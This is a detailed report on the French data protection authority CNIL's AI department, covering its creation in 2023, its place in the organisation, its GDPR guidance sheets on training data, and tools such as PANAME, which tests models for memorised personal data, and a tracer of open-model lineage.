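# The CNIL's Artificial Intelligence Department (Service de l'intelligence artificielle), created in 2023

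## Why did France's data protection authority want an AI department?

The AI department (Service de l'intelligence artificielle) is a team inside the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the independent authority that enforces data protection law in France. On 26 January 2023, the CNIL announced that it was creating the five-person team to deepen its knowledge of artificial intelligence and prepare for an EU law on AI that was still a proposal. The CNIL had already worked on AI for six years, and it described the new team as a continuation that "structures and consolidates a long-standing dynamic" (CNIL, 2023). How accurate that description is depends on what the CNIL's lawyers, engineers and researchers could already do.

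### The CNIL's powers and how they reach AI

In the 1970s the French state planned to give each citizen a number and use it to link all its records, a project called SAFARI. After an outcry, the government set up a commission to propose safeguards, and the commission asked for an independent supervisor. The law of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL to fill that role (CNIL, 2026). A college of 18 members heads it. According to the CNIL's *Status & Composition* (2025), ministers cannot oppose its action, and its chair recruits staff freely.

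The government must consult the CNIL before it sets up files of personal data. The CNIL also handles complaints, advises companies and public bodies, inspects them, orders them to comply and fines them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since May 2018, raised the maximum fine from €150,000 to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Chambers' *Legislative framework*, a guide for lawyers. In 2022 the CNIL carried out 345 inspections, sent 147 formal notices and imposed 21 sanctions, with fines totalling just over €100 million, according to its *Rapport annuel 2022* (2023).

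These powers apply to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, whatever the technology. Under the GDPR, almost anything done with such data counts as "processing", including collecting, storing, combining and sharing it. A hospital that trains a model on patients' scans is processing personal data, and so is an employer who runs job applications through a finished AI system. For the CNIL, AI is therefore legally another kind of data processing, and the authority needed no new statute to deal with it.

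Applying the old rules to the new technique was harder. The Conseil d'État's *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (2022), a study by France's highest administrative court in its role as legal adviser to the government, examined how the rules apply when a public body wants to train a system on data another body holds. A legal basis is seldom a problem, since a public-interest task usually supplies one, but it becomes doubtful when an administration digs through data with no definite purpose. The Conseil d'État was also little worried by data minimisation, the rule against using more data than the purpose requires. It read the rule as a duty to justify each kind of data, which a developer can sometimes meet by replacing names with codes.

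The Conseil d'État considered purpose limitation the decisive rule. Whoever collected data for one purpose may not reuse it in a way "incompatible" with that purpose, and training an AI system is very often a reuse. The Conseil d'État proposed judging compatibility on a scale. The law should presume a reuse compatible if the system is in the same field as the original collection, is built on coded data that people gave freely, and cannot harm them. The opposite end of the scale is a system in an unrelated field, built on sensitive data that people were compelled to provide, which may lead to decisions against them. Most projects fall somewhere in between, and the Conseil d'État wanted public authorities to work out the details of the scale with the CNIL. It described the GDPR's constraints on designing AI systems as "uncertain and often exaggerated".

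These rules do not apply to systems that use no personal data, even if, as the Conseil d'État pointed out, those systems make very important decisions. The EU's AI law, by contrast, covers AI systems whether or not they use personal data.

### Six years of work on AI

The CNIL's first large project on AI was about ethics. A 2016 law on digital matters, the loi pour une République numérique, had asked it to lead discussion of the social and ethical questions that digital technology raises, and it chose algorithms and AI as the topic for 2017. At the CNIL's request, 60 partners, including trade unions, ministries and the insurers' federation, organised 45 events to debate the topic, which about 3,000 people attended. In October, 37 citizens spent a day in Montpellier working through cases on medicine, recruitment, personalised content and education.

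The report, Demiaux and Si Abdallah's *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* (2017), came out that December and drew two principles from the debates. The first was fairness (*loyauté*) towards users as individuals and as a community, whether or not an algorithm handles personal data. The second was vigilance, meaning regular questioning by everyone from designer to end user, because learning algorithms behave in ways that are hard to foresee. *Algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2018), the CNIL's English summary, lists a national platform for auditing algorithms among the report's six recommendations. Machine learning needs enormous quantities of data, while the law requires organisations to collect as little as they can. Demiaux and Si Abdallah asked whether the promises of AI justify changing that balance, a question that would come up again, but they didn't give developers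 a rule they could apply.

Much of the CNIL's research on new technology came from LINC, its Digital Innovation Laboratory. Félicien Vallet of the AI department dates LINC's creation to 2016 (Vallet, in *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données*), and a CNIL (2026) timeline gives the same year for the LINC website, although the CNIL had published its first foresight booklet in 2012. LINC is part of the CNIL's technology directorate. It studies how people use new technologies, runs experiments and builds tools. The CNIL's *Le LINC* (2026) lists engineers, a sociologist and a designer among the team. LINC's best-known AI work before 2023 was probably its September 2020 white paper on voice assistants, which followed a series of articles on them in 2018 and 2019. In June 2022 LINC published a research programme for that year and the next. The CNIL's *LINC* also records that Nataliia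 Bielova, a privacy researcher from Inria, the national institute for computer science, joined the laboratory.

Meanwhile, the CNIL kept encountering AI in its ordinary cases. The government asked for its opinion on CFVR (*ciblage de la fraude et valorisation des requêtes*), a project to help the tax authorities choose whom to audit. Vallet's list of AI systems the CNIL had seen over the years also includes DataJust, a justice ministry project to build a reference scale for compensating injured people, as well as facial recognition in airports and software that scores video job interviews. In health, a CNIL decision of May 2020 concerned a study that involved training an AI system on medical data, to develop and validate algorithms that predict heart failure crises in patients with connected implants.

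Two cases from 2022 show the range of the CNIL's powers. In July it published its position on "augmented" cameras in public spaces, which use software to analyse images, for instance to detect a crowd forming or a car going the wrong way. In October it fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, €20 million.

Between those opinions and fines, the CNIL also tried to explain AI. On 5 April 2022 it published resources for three audiences, which the trade news site ActuIA described. The general public got a glossary and a list of books and films. Professionals got a reminder of the GDPR's principles and a guide to assessing their own AI systems, written with the coming EU law in mind. Specialists got studies on the security of AI systems and on federated learning, a technique for training a model without gathering all the data in one place.

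### An EU law without a French enforcer

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as those used in recruitment or migration control. In January 2023 the EU institutions were still negotiating it, and it was not yet clear who would enforce it in France.

The draft regulation gave governments wide discretion over who would supervise AI. Each member state would name a national supervisory authority to apply the regulation and represent the state in Europe. By default, this body would also be the market surveillance authority, checking AI systems on the market, and would oversee the organisations that certify high-risk systems, but a state could split these functions if it gave reasons. Existing supervisors would stay in charge of products already under EU safety rules, such as medical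 devices. The Conseil d'État noted that even a ministry department could serve as the national authority, because the draft required only objectivity and impartiality.

Prime minister Jean Castex requested a study from the Conseil d'État in June 2021, according to ActuIA. The study, adopted in March 2022 and published on 30 August, recommended making the CNIL the national supervisory authority for AI, mostly for practical reasons. The Conseil d'État argued that a new body would cost more and add to the already large number of institutions in the field. Because a very large number of AI systems also process personal data, a separate AI regulator would leave their makers answering to two authorities, which might interpret the law differently or punish the same conduct twice. The proposed EU AI Act offered a precedent for combining the two roles, since it would make the European Data Protection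 Supervisor responsible for supervising the EU institutions' own AI systems. The Conseil d'État envisaged the CNIL leading a network in which the regulators of finance, telecoms or energy would handle AI in their own fields.

All this was conditional on a "deep transformation" of the CNIL, according to *S'engager dans l'intelligence artificielle pour un meilleur service public* (2022), the Conseil d'État's press release for the study. According to the study itself, the CNIL was among the most modestly funded data protection authorities in Europe, even allowing for the size of the country. It had received only 25 extra posts in 2022, whereas Britain had doubled the staff of its own authority when the GDPR arrived. The CNIL's pay also made it hard to recruit experienced people. The Conseil d'État wanted massive and immediate investment in the CNIL, and it wanted the college to include AI specialists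 and people from the world of innovation.

The Conseil d'État's study also called for the CNIL to change how it dealt with administrations. They had complained that the CNIL sometimes intervened too late or too rigidly, so that projects were delayed or abandoned, and said they would rather have a knowledgeable person to consult early on. The study therefore insisted that most of any new funding should go to advice and support, and less to authorisations, inspections and sanctions. Both the study and the administrations had an interest in this view, since the study was about getting more AI into public services and the CNIL supervises the bodies that complained.

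The CNIL said that its new department "notably echoes" this study, but the match is only partial. The study contains no proposal for a five-person team, and the English text of the announcement understates the Conseil d'État's advice, describing it as a recommendation that the CNIL become "one of the national supervisory authorities". The CNIL could not carry out most of the programme on its own, because the law fixes the make-up of its college and the budget ministry sets its payroll and number of posts, but it could reorganise its staff without waiting for anyone else.

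Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's chair, gave a further reason in her foreword to the 2022 annual report. She wrote that whatever roles the government assigned under the new EU digital laws, the CNIL was "part of the equation" because the GDPR would apply alongside those laws, especially the AI Act. The foreword appeared in May 2023, after the decision, so it may make the motives look slightly neater than they were. Her reasoning is still sound, since even without a role under the AI Act, the CNIL would have had to judge AI systems under the GDPR.

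In its announcement, the CNIL cited voice assistants, the screening of job applications and the fight against tax fraud as examples of the spread of AI. It did not give ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, as a reason for creating the department.

### What the existing teams lacked

At the end of 2022 the CNIL had about 260 staff. Its staff report, *Rapport social unique 2022* (2025), lists 87 lawyers, 13 expert engineers and 9 auditors of information systems, and no job title in it mentions AI. Titles are only a rough guide to who worked on AI. One LINC engineer who joined in late 2022 works mainly on AI and on re-identification, which means tracing supposedly anonymous data back to individuals, and the lawyers who dealt with CFVR or the heart implant study must have learned something about models from that work. The CNIL had grown quickly, from a ceiling of 220 full-time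 posts in 2020 to 262 in 2022, but it attributed the 25 posts added in 2022 mainly to the workload from the GDPR.

The account of a "long-standing dynamic" is the CNIL's own, but dated decisions and publications support it. Before it had an AI department, the CNIL had already given an opinion on an AI project, fined a facial recognition company and explained machine learning to the public. But the knowledge gained from the ethics debate, the research at LINC and individual cases was not collected in one place. "Structures" is a fair word for putting specialists in one team that the others could call on.

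On several points, the CNIL had little to "consolidate". Vallet's presentation lists questions that AI raised for the CNIL for the first time, including how to build a training database lawfully, whether a model trained on personal data is itself subject to restrictions, and how to audit an AI system. Auditing had been under discussion since the 2017 report called for its national platform. Many companies and public bodies had asked the CNIL whether what they wanted to do with training data was legal. The CNIL had some practical information sheets and the self-assessment guide, but it had yet to clarify its position, and it promised to do so in the same announcement that created the department. According to the announcement's title, the CNIL "begins to work on learning databases", its term for the collections of data used to train or improve AI systems.

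## What was created in January 2023, and how does it work inside the CNIL?

### The announcement

The CNIL's English text about the new department is dated 26 January 2023, but the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had reported the plan a day earlier in a news item, *CNIL to add AI division, begin work on machine learning* (2023). The CNIL wrote that five people would work in the department, "including legal experts and specialized engineers". It did not say how many of each there would be, or whether they were new recruits or came from other teams.

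The department employs people from different professions because its problems span several disciplines, according to an interview in Polytechnique Insights' *Is it possible to regulate AI*. For example, one of the CNIL's open questions at the time was whether a model trained on personal data is itself subject to restrictions. Answering it requires both finding out what the model has memorised and knowing what the law counts as personal data.

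The AI department is a *service*, the CNIL's term for a unit inside a *direction*, or directorate, so the English word "department" makes it sound larger than it is. The organisation chart in the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) shows seven directorates and 25 *services*, including the AI department.

The CNIL put the new team in its technology directorate, under Bertrand Pailhès. According to IAPP's short biography, *Bertrand Pailhés*, he was an engineer who worked in the CNIL's technological expertise department before moving to ministers' offices in 2013. There he worked on the 2016 digital law that later led the CNIL to hold its debate on algorithms. He coordinated the government's national AI strategy from July 2018 and returned to the CNIL as director in November 2019.

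### The four missions

The first mission in the announcement is to improve understanding of AI systems inside the CNIL and among professionals and the public. The CNIL's lawyers and inspectors need this understanding because they cannot ask a company for the right documents if they don't know how it built its model.

The second is to strengthen the CNIL's expertise in identifying and preventing the privacy risks of AI systems. For example, a model may reproduce personal data it was trained on, and ordinary checks on a company's files would not reveal this.

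The third mission, preparing for the AI Act, was the hardest to define because the CNIL might end up with a large role under the law or almost none.

The fourth is to develop relations with universities, start-ups, companies and others working on AI. The CNIL needed these contacts immediately because it planned to meet public and private organisations before drafting its recommendations on learning databases.

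All four missions concern knowledge, preparation or contacts. The CNIL mentions complaints and corrective measures only later in the announcement, when it describes the department's "transversal role", meaning its work for other teams. In a more recent recruitment notice, copied on the job site Jobijoba, the CNIL describes a stronger role, in which the team carries out the technical and legal regulation of AI together with the departments responsible for each sector. The team's tasks still include explaining AI systems and maintaining relations with outside organisations.

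### From a request to a decision

Most organisations that deal with the CNIL about AI will first meet a team other than the AI department. For example, if a ministry sends the CNIL a draft decree on using an AI system to select files for checking, the legal support directorate, led by Thomas Dautieu, handles the request. This directorate divides much of its work by field, with separate departments for health, state affairs and public freedoms, the digital economy and finance, and social affairs and local authorities. Under the 2023 arrangement, the AI department works with the directorate on the government's requests for advice.

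The college then decides in a weekly plenary session, where a rapporteur presents a report and a draft text. The chair can ask the staff member in charge of the file to speak during the discussion. One member, Claude Castelluccia, a research director at Inria, has AI as his field. The CNIL adopted 133 deliberations in 2025 across all subjects, not only AI, and 90 of them were opinions on draft laws, decrees and similar texts.

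The AI department and the legal support directorate also work together on soft law such as guidelines and recommendations, which the college examines. In interviews in the annual report for 2025, Dautieu and the head of a department for economic affairs explain the CNIL's AI recommendations, while an AI engineer explains how people can stop chatbot providers from training models on their conversations. This is consistent with lawyers presenting the legal position and engineers dealing with the technology, but a few interviews are not enough to establish who wrote what.

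When companies and public bodies ask about their own projects, the legal support directorate may call in the AI department if a project uses AI systems "of particular complexity", according to the CNIL's announcement. The lawyers can therefore handle simpler cases themselves. The CNIL handled 1,351 requests for advice in 2025, and even if only a small share of them involved AI, a team of this size would need a filter like this.

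Local authorities are one example of this work for other teams. At a hearing in September 2024, a CNIL representative said the CNIL was in constant contact with local authorities' data protection officers (Ville de Paris, 2025). The representative added that AI was an important issue for these authorities and that the CNIL had taken it into account thanks to the AI department, headed by the computer scientist Félicien Vallet.

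The directorate for the exercise of rights and complaints examines complaints, such as one from a job applicant rejected by software. The directorate for investigations and sanctions carries out inspections on the organisation's premises, online, through documents or at a hearing. The AI department gives both directorates technical support, for instance by helping them understand what a model does with the data it receives, but it does not take over their cases.

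The AI department cannot impose sanctions either. The CNIL's chair can order an organisation to comply, but the restricted committee (*formation restreinte*) imposes sanctions. It consists of five members of the college and a president, who cannot be the CNIL's chair. At a hearing, the committee listens to the rapporteur, the accused organisation, the government's commissioner and, if necessary, the secretary-general or a staff member they choose. The accused organisation speaks last. The secretary-general could therefore choose an AI specialist to explain a system to the committee, but the specialist would have no vote.

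Since 2022 the committee's president, or another member chosen by the president, has been able to rule alone on cases without particular difficulty, with a maximum fine of €20,000. This procedure accounted for 67 of the 83 sanctions in 2025. It would be a poor fit for a dispute over how a complex model works.

The CNIL's internal rules on signatures confirm the department's advisory position. The CNIL's *Décision du 15 juin 2026 portant délégation de signature du secrétaire général* (2026) lists the staff who may sign documents on the chair's behalf. The directors responsible for complaints and investigations may sign certain corrective measures. The head of the health department may sign documents on requests to use health data. The technology director may sign only for the release of administrative documents, and the head of the AI department is not on the list.

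The announcement says the department will contribute to texts of the EDPB, the body in which Europe's data protection authorities agree common positions, but doesn't specify how. The CNIL also has a department for European and international affairs, which is outside the seven directorates, and a college member who covers European affairs. The AI department therefore probably supplies the technical and legal content for texts about AI, while others manage the negotiations.

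### The department, LINC and the technological expertise department

The department's remaining task is to run experiments, which it shares with LINC, another part of the technology directorate. The directorate also includes the technological expertise department. The CNIL (2024) described the directorate's main mission as making technological expertise available to all departments and keeping the whole institution informed about innovation.

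The AI department handles technical questions specific to AI, and the technological expertise department handles other technologies. Under that division, the technological expertise department would deal with a stolen database of chatbot users' passwords, while the AI department would examine a chatbot that repeats people's details from its training data. Many real cases will involve both. When a National Assembly inquiry questioned the CNIL about France's dependence on foreign digital technology on 15 April 2026, Florent Della Valle, head of the technological expertise department, appeared with the CNIL's chair and Dautieu, but nobody from the AI department did (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2026).

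LINC has more freedom to choose its subjects, and AI is only one of them. In January 2025 it published an assessment of how ten social networks handle people's right to see their data. The same year it did research on explainability, the problem of making an AI system's results understandable. Such research can compare methods without settling the legal question. The AI department has to help a colleague answer a narrower question, such as whether the explanation a bank gives a rejected customer is good enough.

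The boundary between the two teams is loose in practice. Félicien Vallet coordinates the CNIL's work on AI and also contributes regularly to LINC, according to his IAPP speaker profile. His slides from October 2024 present the department alongside all four of the CNIL's general missions: informing people and protecting their rights, advising organisations, anticipating new technology, and inspecting and sanctioning (Vallet).

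### New directors, a new name and a second supervisor

Vallet has engineering and doctoral degrees in computer science from Télécom Paris. Before joining the CNIL, he was a researcher at the National Audiovisual Institute, where he was interested in speech processing and in automatically extracting information from recordings, according to the OECD's page *Félicien Vallet*. He was head of the department by the Paris hearing in September 2024. His IAPP profile lists the same title and a talk at the association's European congress in 2025.

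The director above him has changed twice. Michel Combot succeeded Pailhès on 1 October 2024. He had been a senior official at the telecoms and broadcasting regulators, but came to the CNIL from Numeum, which represents France's digital industry. The CNIL cited his knowledge of how regulators work together, which would be useful if several authorities were to share responsibility for the AI Act. Combot then left to run the national radio frequencies agency. Rémi Stefanini, previously a delegate for the digital transition at the commerce ministry, was due to take over on 15 April 2026, according to MLex's *Stefanini appointed as new AI and tech director at French privacy watchdog* (2026).

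The directorate also changed its name under Combot, between December 2024 and June 2025. The CNIL's *Décision du 11 décembre 2024 portant délégation de signature du secrétaire général* (2024) lists him as director of "technologies and innovation", while its *Décision du 2 juin 2025 portant délégation de signature du secrétaire général* (2025) lists him as director of "technologies, innovation and artificial intelligence". The change may have been part of a wider reorganisation, because the later decision also shows that the CNIL had split its directorate for rights protection and sanctions in two, with a new director of investigations and sanctions in post from 13 January 2025.

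The department's supervision has also changed. In January 2023 the CNIL placed it in the technology directorate and said it would "closely collaborate" with the legal support directorate. The later recruitment notice describes it as under the joint supervision (*cotutelle*) of the technology and legal support directors. The same wording appears in an undated CNIL notice for an AI engineer, *Ingénieure / ingénieur IA au service de l'intelligence artificielle*, copied on the site Job Today. Both notices use the directorate's newer name, so they date from December 2024 at the earliest.

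On paper, joint supervision gives the legal side more influence than the original plan did, because a director who supervises a team can help set its priorities instead of having to ask for its time. It is unclear how the two directors settle disagreements, and the CNIL's September 2025 organisation chart still shows the department only under the technology directorate. Still, the arrangement suits a team that employs both lawyers and engineers and produces much of its guidance with the legal support directorate.

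### How many people work there?

The CNIL has given four different figures for the size of the department. It announced five people in January 2023. The notice on Jobijoba gives seven and the one on Job Today gives eight, both including the head. In her foreword to the 2025 annual report, published in May 2026, Marie-Laure Denis wrote that the department "today" had six people and would need reinforcement.

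The figures may differ because a recruitment notice can describe the team as it will be once the new person arrives, while Denis appears to have counted the people in post. One vacancy would explain the difference between six and seven. The difference between six and eight would require two vacancies, or a change in staff between the two counts. Temporary staff could also explain the gap, since the CNIL gave its operational directorates extra months of fixed-term contracts in 2025. Denis's six is the safest figure because it comes from a dated CNIL publication, whereas the notices were available for this report only as copies on job sites.

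The department's six people make up about 2 per cent of the 303 staff the CNIL had in 2025. Its earlier five were also about 2 per cent of the 270 full-time equivalents that the annual report for 2025 gives for 2022. The department has therefore grown at about the same pace as the rest of the CNIL, even though the directorate it belongs to now has AI in its name.

The technology directorate had 11 per cent of the CNIL's staff at the end of 2025, or about 33 people, and the AI department made up a little under a fifth of it. In September 2024 the CNIL had put the directorate at around fifty people, but that figure included the department that runs the CNIL's own computer systems. By September 2025 those systems had a separate directorate, which had 6 per cent of staff at the end of the year, or about 18 people. Together the two directorates had about 51 people, so the technology directorate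 almost certainly shrank because that department moved out.

The department's workload depends more on the teams it serves. At the end of 2025, the directorates for legal support, for complaints, and for investigations and sanctions employed about 150 people, half of the CNIL's staff. The AI department has six people, or one specialist for every 25 colleagues who might ask for help with a case.

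## What has come of the department's work?

The department's first major subject was the legality of databases used to train AI. The CNIL promised the organisations that had asked about it several publications "during 2023", but did not finish its main guidance until July 2025. By then the guidance also covered trained models, which the CNIL had at first left out.

### From learning databases to 13 guidance sheets

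In January 2023 the CNIL limited the programme to the development of AI systems, which included designing them, preparing the data, training them and improving them later. The programme covered data whether it came from the people concerned, data brokers or open sources. The CNIL excluded systems already in use and left trained models and their distribution for separate work later. A hospital could therefore expect help with building a database of patients' scans, but not with how doctors should use the finished system or whether the hospital could share the model with others.

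The CNIL planned tools for creating and using databases, and practical sheets on common situations such as building a data warehouse or working with coded data. It also planned to put its drafts out to public consultation and then revise them.

The department's task soon widened because of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In May 2023 the CNIL published an action plan on AI, which it linked to recent news about systems "such as ChatGPT". According to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025), many organisations had questions about applying the GDPR to AI, particularly after generative AI emerged.

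The first sheets were open to consultation until 16 November 2023, according to OpenDataFrance's *La CNIL ouvre une consultation sur la constitution de bases de données*. A second consultation followed in 2024. When the annual report for 2024 came out in April 2025, the CNIL had finalised nine of the 12 sheets it had put to consultation. It had issued two recommendations in February 2025, on informing people and on respecting their rights. It added one on legitimate interest in June. Three more followed on 22 July, covering data annotation, security, and whether a trained model falls under the GDPR.

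The completed set has 13 sheets and a checklist. It guides developers through working out which legal regime applies, choosing a purpose and a legal basis, collecting the data, and securing the system.

The CNIL had only drafts ready by its 2023 deadline, and the full set of sheets came more than a year and a half late. Consulting the public twice took time, and the sheet on trained models drew on a European opinion that was not issued until December 2024. Meanwhile, developers were building systems, and those who needed a settled answer on legitimate interest had to wait until June 2025.

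Systems in use have received less attention. In June 2025 the CNIL published two sets of questions and answers on AI in schools, one for teachers and one for those legally responsible for the data. In July the CNIL (2025) said it was working on AI in health and in the workplace. It planned to issue further recommendations in the second half of the year on how responsibility is divided between those who design a model, those who reuse it and those who build it into a product.

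### Legitimate interest: an example

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one, but a developer cannot realistically ask everyone whose name appears on millions of web pages. Many developers therefore rely on legitimate interest, which allows an organisation to use data for its own ends under three conditions. As the CNIL summarises them in its annual report for 2025, the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary, and the processing must not disproportionately harm the rights and interests of the people concerned.

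Suppose a company wants to train a writing assistant on public web pages, including news sites, blogs and discussion forums. The pages are public, but they still contain personal data, so copying them is processing under the GDPR.

The first condition is probably the easiest to meet. Developing a lawful commercial product is normally a legitimate interest, provided the company can say clearly what the product is for. A company building a tool to identify strangers from their photographs would have a much weaker case.

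Under the second condition, the company must show that it needs this data to reach its goal. A writing assistant needs a great deal of text but has little use for telephone numbers or lists of members' addresses. The company should remove such details where it can and leave out sites that add nothing useful. If a collection without personal data would work as well, the company will struggle to show that it needs the web pages.

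The third condition is the hardest, because the same collection affects people differently. A minister quoted in a newspaper can expect others to reuse the quotation, but someone who described an illness on a support forum ten years ago probably didn't expect a company to train a model on it. The company can reduce the harm by excluding such forums, removing names before training, and giving people an easy way to object. A company that collects everything and offers no safeguards will probably fail this condition even if it meets the other two.

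Publishing the model openly can affect the assessment in both directions. The CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interests* (2024), an earlier sheet on open source models, advises considering the potential benefits of openness but also calls for safeguards to limit the harm.

Even if the company meets all three conditions, people must be able to learn that their data is being used for training, and to exercise their rights to access it, correct it, object to its use and have it erased, as the commentary *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* explains. The three conditions give the company a way to justify its project, but two careful lawyers could still disagree about the forum.

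### Who wrote the guidance, and who commented on it?

Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's chair, wrote in her foreword to the annual report for 2025 that creating the department had allowed the CNIL to do substantial work, notably the practical sheets. In the previous year's report, Claude Castelluccia, the college member responsible for AI, said the department played a "key role" in developing recommendations and audit tools and in supporting organisations.

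Both of them help run the CNIL, so they are not neutral judges of its choices, and neither says which sheets the department drafted. In the annual report for 2025, the head of the economic affairs department said the CNIL started with the design stage partly because organisations had asked for this and partly because it wanted developers to build in data protection from the start. No team is credited with the sheets in the July 2025 announcement. They were probably joint work by the AI department and the CNIL's lawyers, as the CNIL had planned in 2023.

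Companies, researchers, associations, trade unions and legal advisers took part in the consultations. CIPL (2024), an information policy think tank, replied to the second. The CNIL's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 list these groups and present the consultations as a way to keep the guidance close to the groups' concerns. But neither report sets out what developers or civil society groups objected to, or which objections the CNIL accepted, so the reports don't show how much the criticism changed the guidance.

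The CNIL acknowledges that small firms may lack the time and expertise to apply all this. In response, it added a summary and a checklist, and started developing software for the most technical part, testing a trained model.

### The European opinion on trained models

Training a model adjusts numbers in it, called weights, rather than storing the training data as a database would. Even so, someone with access to the model can sometimes extract information about the data, which specialists call "memorisation". One of the questions the CNIL had put off in January 2023 was whether the GDPR applies to the model itself.

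According to the CNIL's summary, the EDPB's December 2024 opinion found that the GDPR applies in many cases to AI models trained on personal data, because these models can memorise it. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, will very often have to demonstrate that it resists attempts to extract the data. The CNIL's July 2025 sheet explains how to carry out and document this analysis. The CNIL also suggested technical measures, such as strong filters in the system around the model, to prevent the processing of personal data.

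The CNIL's annual report for 2025 and its announcements that year describe this opinion and what followed from it, but mention no contribution by the AI department. The department may well have helped, since it was meant to contribute to the EDPB's work.

### PANAME, a tool for testing models

The opinion created a practical problem because most developers have no ready way to run such tests. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the announcement of a project called Privacy Auditing of AI Models, lists three obstacles: the research is scattered, the available code often needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and there is no common standard for the tests. The project began in June 2025 and was due to last 18 months. It aims to produce a software library, at least partly open source, that developers can use to test their own models.

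Four partners share the work. PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on regulating digital platforms, does most of the development. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks on computer systems. A privacy research project led by Inria provides scientific leadership, and the CNIL steers the project and supplies the legal framework.

A developer must give the library some form of access to the model. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for organisations to try the library, suggests loading the model directly, connecting through an internal interface or supplying it with predictions calculated in advance. Some tests may also need internal values, such as the model's error on a given example. The call describes three main kinds of test.

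- **Membership inference** asks whether a particular person's data was in the training set. In the CNIL's example, a tester gives a medical model Mr X's file, and the model returns "ill" with a probability of 99.8 per cent. Such unusual confidence may mean that the file was in the training data. To check, the tester can train several substitute models, including some files and leaving out others, and compare how they behave with how the real model behaves.
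- **Attribute inference** tries to fill in a missing detail. The tester knows someone's age, sex and postcode, but not their income, and tries different values. If the model's confidence jumps at €80,000 but not at €20,000, the higher figure may be the person's real income.
- **Reconstruction** tries to recreate the original data. The tester starts with an image of random grey pixels and asks a face recognition model how likely it is to be Mr Dupont. The answer might be 0.01 per cent. The tester then adjusts the pixels in whichever direction raises the score, and repeats this until a blurred but recognisable face appears.

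The results indicate how much information these attacks can extract, and the developer can use them to assess whether the GDPR applies to the model. A successful attack is strong evidence that the model has retained personal data, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it has not, since the library covers only certain attacks and a better one might succeed. The tests also cannot establish whether the developer collected the training data lawfully.

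Testing can involve personal data, because a successful attack may extract information about real people. According to the CNIL's call, the tests can count as scientific research and are presumed compatible with the original purpose of training the model. But each participant must have obtained its model and data lawfully, identify its own legal basis, keep the tests in a secure environment and not use the results to make decisions about individuals.

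The partners planned to start the trials with a workshop on 13 April 2026, report the results in June and publish the library in the autumn. It is unclear whether they have kept to the autumn date. The AI department's share of the work is also unclear, because the launch announcement and the call for testers name the CNIL as a partner but none of its departments.

### A family tree of open models

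Developers often publish a model's weights so that others can download and adapt it. If a test shows that a model has memorised someone's data, models adapted from it may have the same problem. The CNIL's model-tracing tool, Genmod, lets users explore which published models derive from which.

The department's role in this tool's development is much better documented. The CNIL's *AI* (2026), a notice about the tool's latest version, states that the AI department developed it in collaboration with LINC. In *Open source AI project* (2025), Nicolas Berkouk, an AI scientific expert, and Anna Charles, an AI intern, described the study behind the tool. They wrote that the department was in charge of the study, and that only department members and one postdoctoral researcher from Sciences Po would have access to the study's personal data.

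The tool uses public information from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The platform offered about two million models by September 2025, according to the CNIL's note explaining the tool, *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte*. The study's data included the names or pseudonyms of the people who published the models. Because these are personal data, Berkouk and Charles explained how those people could object or ask for their data to be deleted.

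A user chooses a model and receives a list of its ancestors (the models it derives from) and its descendants (the models derived from it). The note describes four ways to make a new model from an existing one: training it further on specialised data, rounding its weights to save memory, adapting it so that it needs little computing power, or merging it with another model. In the simplest case, someone trains model 1 on a dataset containing personal data, someone else makes model 2 from model 1, and a third person makes model 3 from model 2. Anyone who finds personal data in model 1 then knows to check the other two.

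But the tool does not test the models. Berkouk and Charles wrote only that the derived models are "likely" to contain the data, and further training or merging may change what a model retains. The tool relies on public information from one platform, so it will miss models published elsewhere, and probably also those whose makers do not name the models they built on. It would work well alongside PANAME, which tests individual models but does not trace the models derived from them.

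Finding the right model does not guarantee that anyone will delete the data. People have rights over models that fall under the GDPR, but these rights have limits, according to the CNIL's note. For example, the organisation responsible may refuse a request that is clearly unfounded or excessive, or one where it cannot identify the person in the data.

The CNIL calls the tool experimental. It was first released in December 2025 according to the CNIL's annual report for that year, or in November according to the 2026 notice. The version announced on 26 August 2026 added an English interface and weekly updates. A search through all generations of a model's family now takes about twenty seconds on average. The original study was due to end in October 2025 unless the CNIL needed to continue it, so the later version suggests that the CNIL found the tool worth keeping.

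### Advice to three public services

The CNIL also helped individual projects through a "sandbox", a programme in which it gives selected organisations legal and technical support and publishes the lessons for others. In one round, on AI in public services, it selected four projects and promised some help to four more.

According to the annual report for 2025, the CNIL supported three projects in 2024. The report does not explain what happened to the fourth. The three were *Conseils Personnalisés*, by the public employment service France Travail; *Ekonom IA*, by the Nantes metropolitan authority; and *PRIV-IA*, with the Paris transport operator RATP. The CNIL published its conclusions in April 2025.

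The work covered building training databases, limiting the personal data used by generative AI, and a new method of capturing video. It also dealt with what counts as meaningful human intervention. An employment adviser who approves every suggestion from an AI system without examining it is formally involved but has little influence on the result. Such questions concern systems in use, which the learning-database programme had excluded.

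The annual report credits only "the teams" with this work, so the AI department's part in the sandbox is likely but not documented.

### Help with investigations

The one clear public example of the department examining a product for a possible inquiry is its analysis of DeepSeek's chatbot. In January 2025, when the Chinese company was attracting worldwide attention, a CNIL spokesperson said the AI department was "currently analysing this tool", according to Cyprus Mail's *French privacy watchdog to quiz DeepSeek on AI data protection* (2025). The CNIL planned to question the company about how the chatbot worked and what risks it posed to people's data. The statement confirms that the department did technical work on a specific company's product, but not what it found or whether the CNIL took action as a result.

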